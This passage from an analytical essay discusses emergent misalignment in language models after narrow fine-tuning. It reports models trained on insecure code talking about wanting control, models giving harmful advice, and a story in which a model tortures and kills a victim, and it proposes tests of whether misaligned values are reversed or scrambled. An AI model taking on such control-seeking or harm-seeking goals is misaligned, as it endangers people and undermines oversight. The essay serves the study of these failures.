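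Other findings suggest that emergent misalignment in chatbots isn't a simple reversal of a model's values. If it were, all kinds of bad training should lead to the same bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found instead that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tended to give harmful advice. However, *Follow the Gradient* cites work in which different kinds of harmful training converged on a shared internal direction for general misalignment. That work suggests that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than misalignment in one area.

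Both findings could be right if the models share a general tendency towards bad behaviour and each also learns something from its own examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is correct. The explanation based on stories about villains is also incomplete. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and colleagues tried four versions of the pretraining data, and even the model that behaved best at first became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

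### Results that would count for or against the claim

The usual tests can't distinguish a model whose goal is for people to be dead from one whose goal is for them to be alive and miserable, because both would give alarming answers about what they would do as ruler of the world. This is the most important distinction for the claim about best and worst futures, since the first goal is at the zero point and the second is far below it. In the story about the betrayed friend, the model makes its victim suffer and then ends the suffering by killing them, whereas an AI that minimized V would have kept the victim alive.

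Researchers could use the method of Mazeika and colleagues to measure a model's utilities for a few hundred outcomes before and after it becomes misaligned, and then correlate the two sets. A correlation near −1 would mean that the model's values had reversed, one near 0 that they had been scrambled, and one near +1 that only the way it talks had changed. The outcomes would have to include people living well, people dying, and people living in misery. A model with reversed values would rank misery first, death second, and a good life last.

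| Test | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare utilities before and after misalignment | The ranking reverses, with misery above death | The ranking is scrambled, or death comes first |
| Reverse the reward late in training, for models with more and less training in human values | The better-taught models do worse things to people | The amount of such training makes no difference, or protects people |
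| Give agents long tasks in which affecting people lowers their score | They give up points to change people's condition, for better or worse | They ignore people unless it helps the score |

The first two tests are relevant to the argument that good values make the opposite values easy to reach. The third is relevant to concentration because it concerns which goals training tends to produce. METR's finding is weak evidence against the claim about concentration, but it comes from a single incident in which the agents didn't face such a choice.

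A positive result on the third test would be the most significant, if it held up across many tasks and after further training. Systems can easily give consistent answers about the value of a life, but an agent that repeatedly accepted a lower score to help or harm people, without being asked, would have something much more like a goal. Even then, a preference worth a few points in a test might disappear or grow in a system with far more power.
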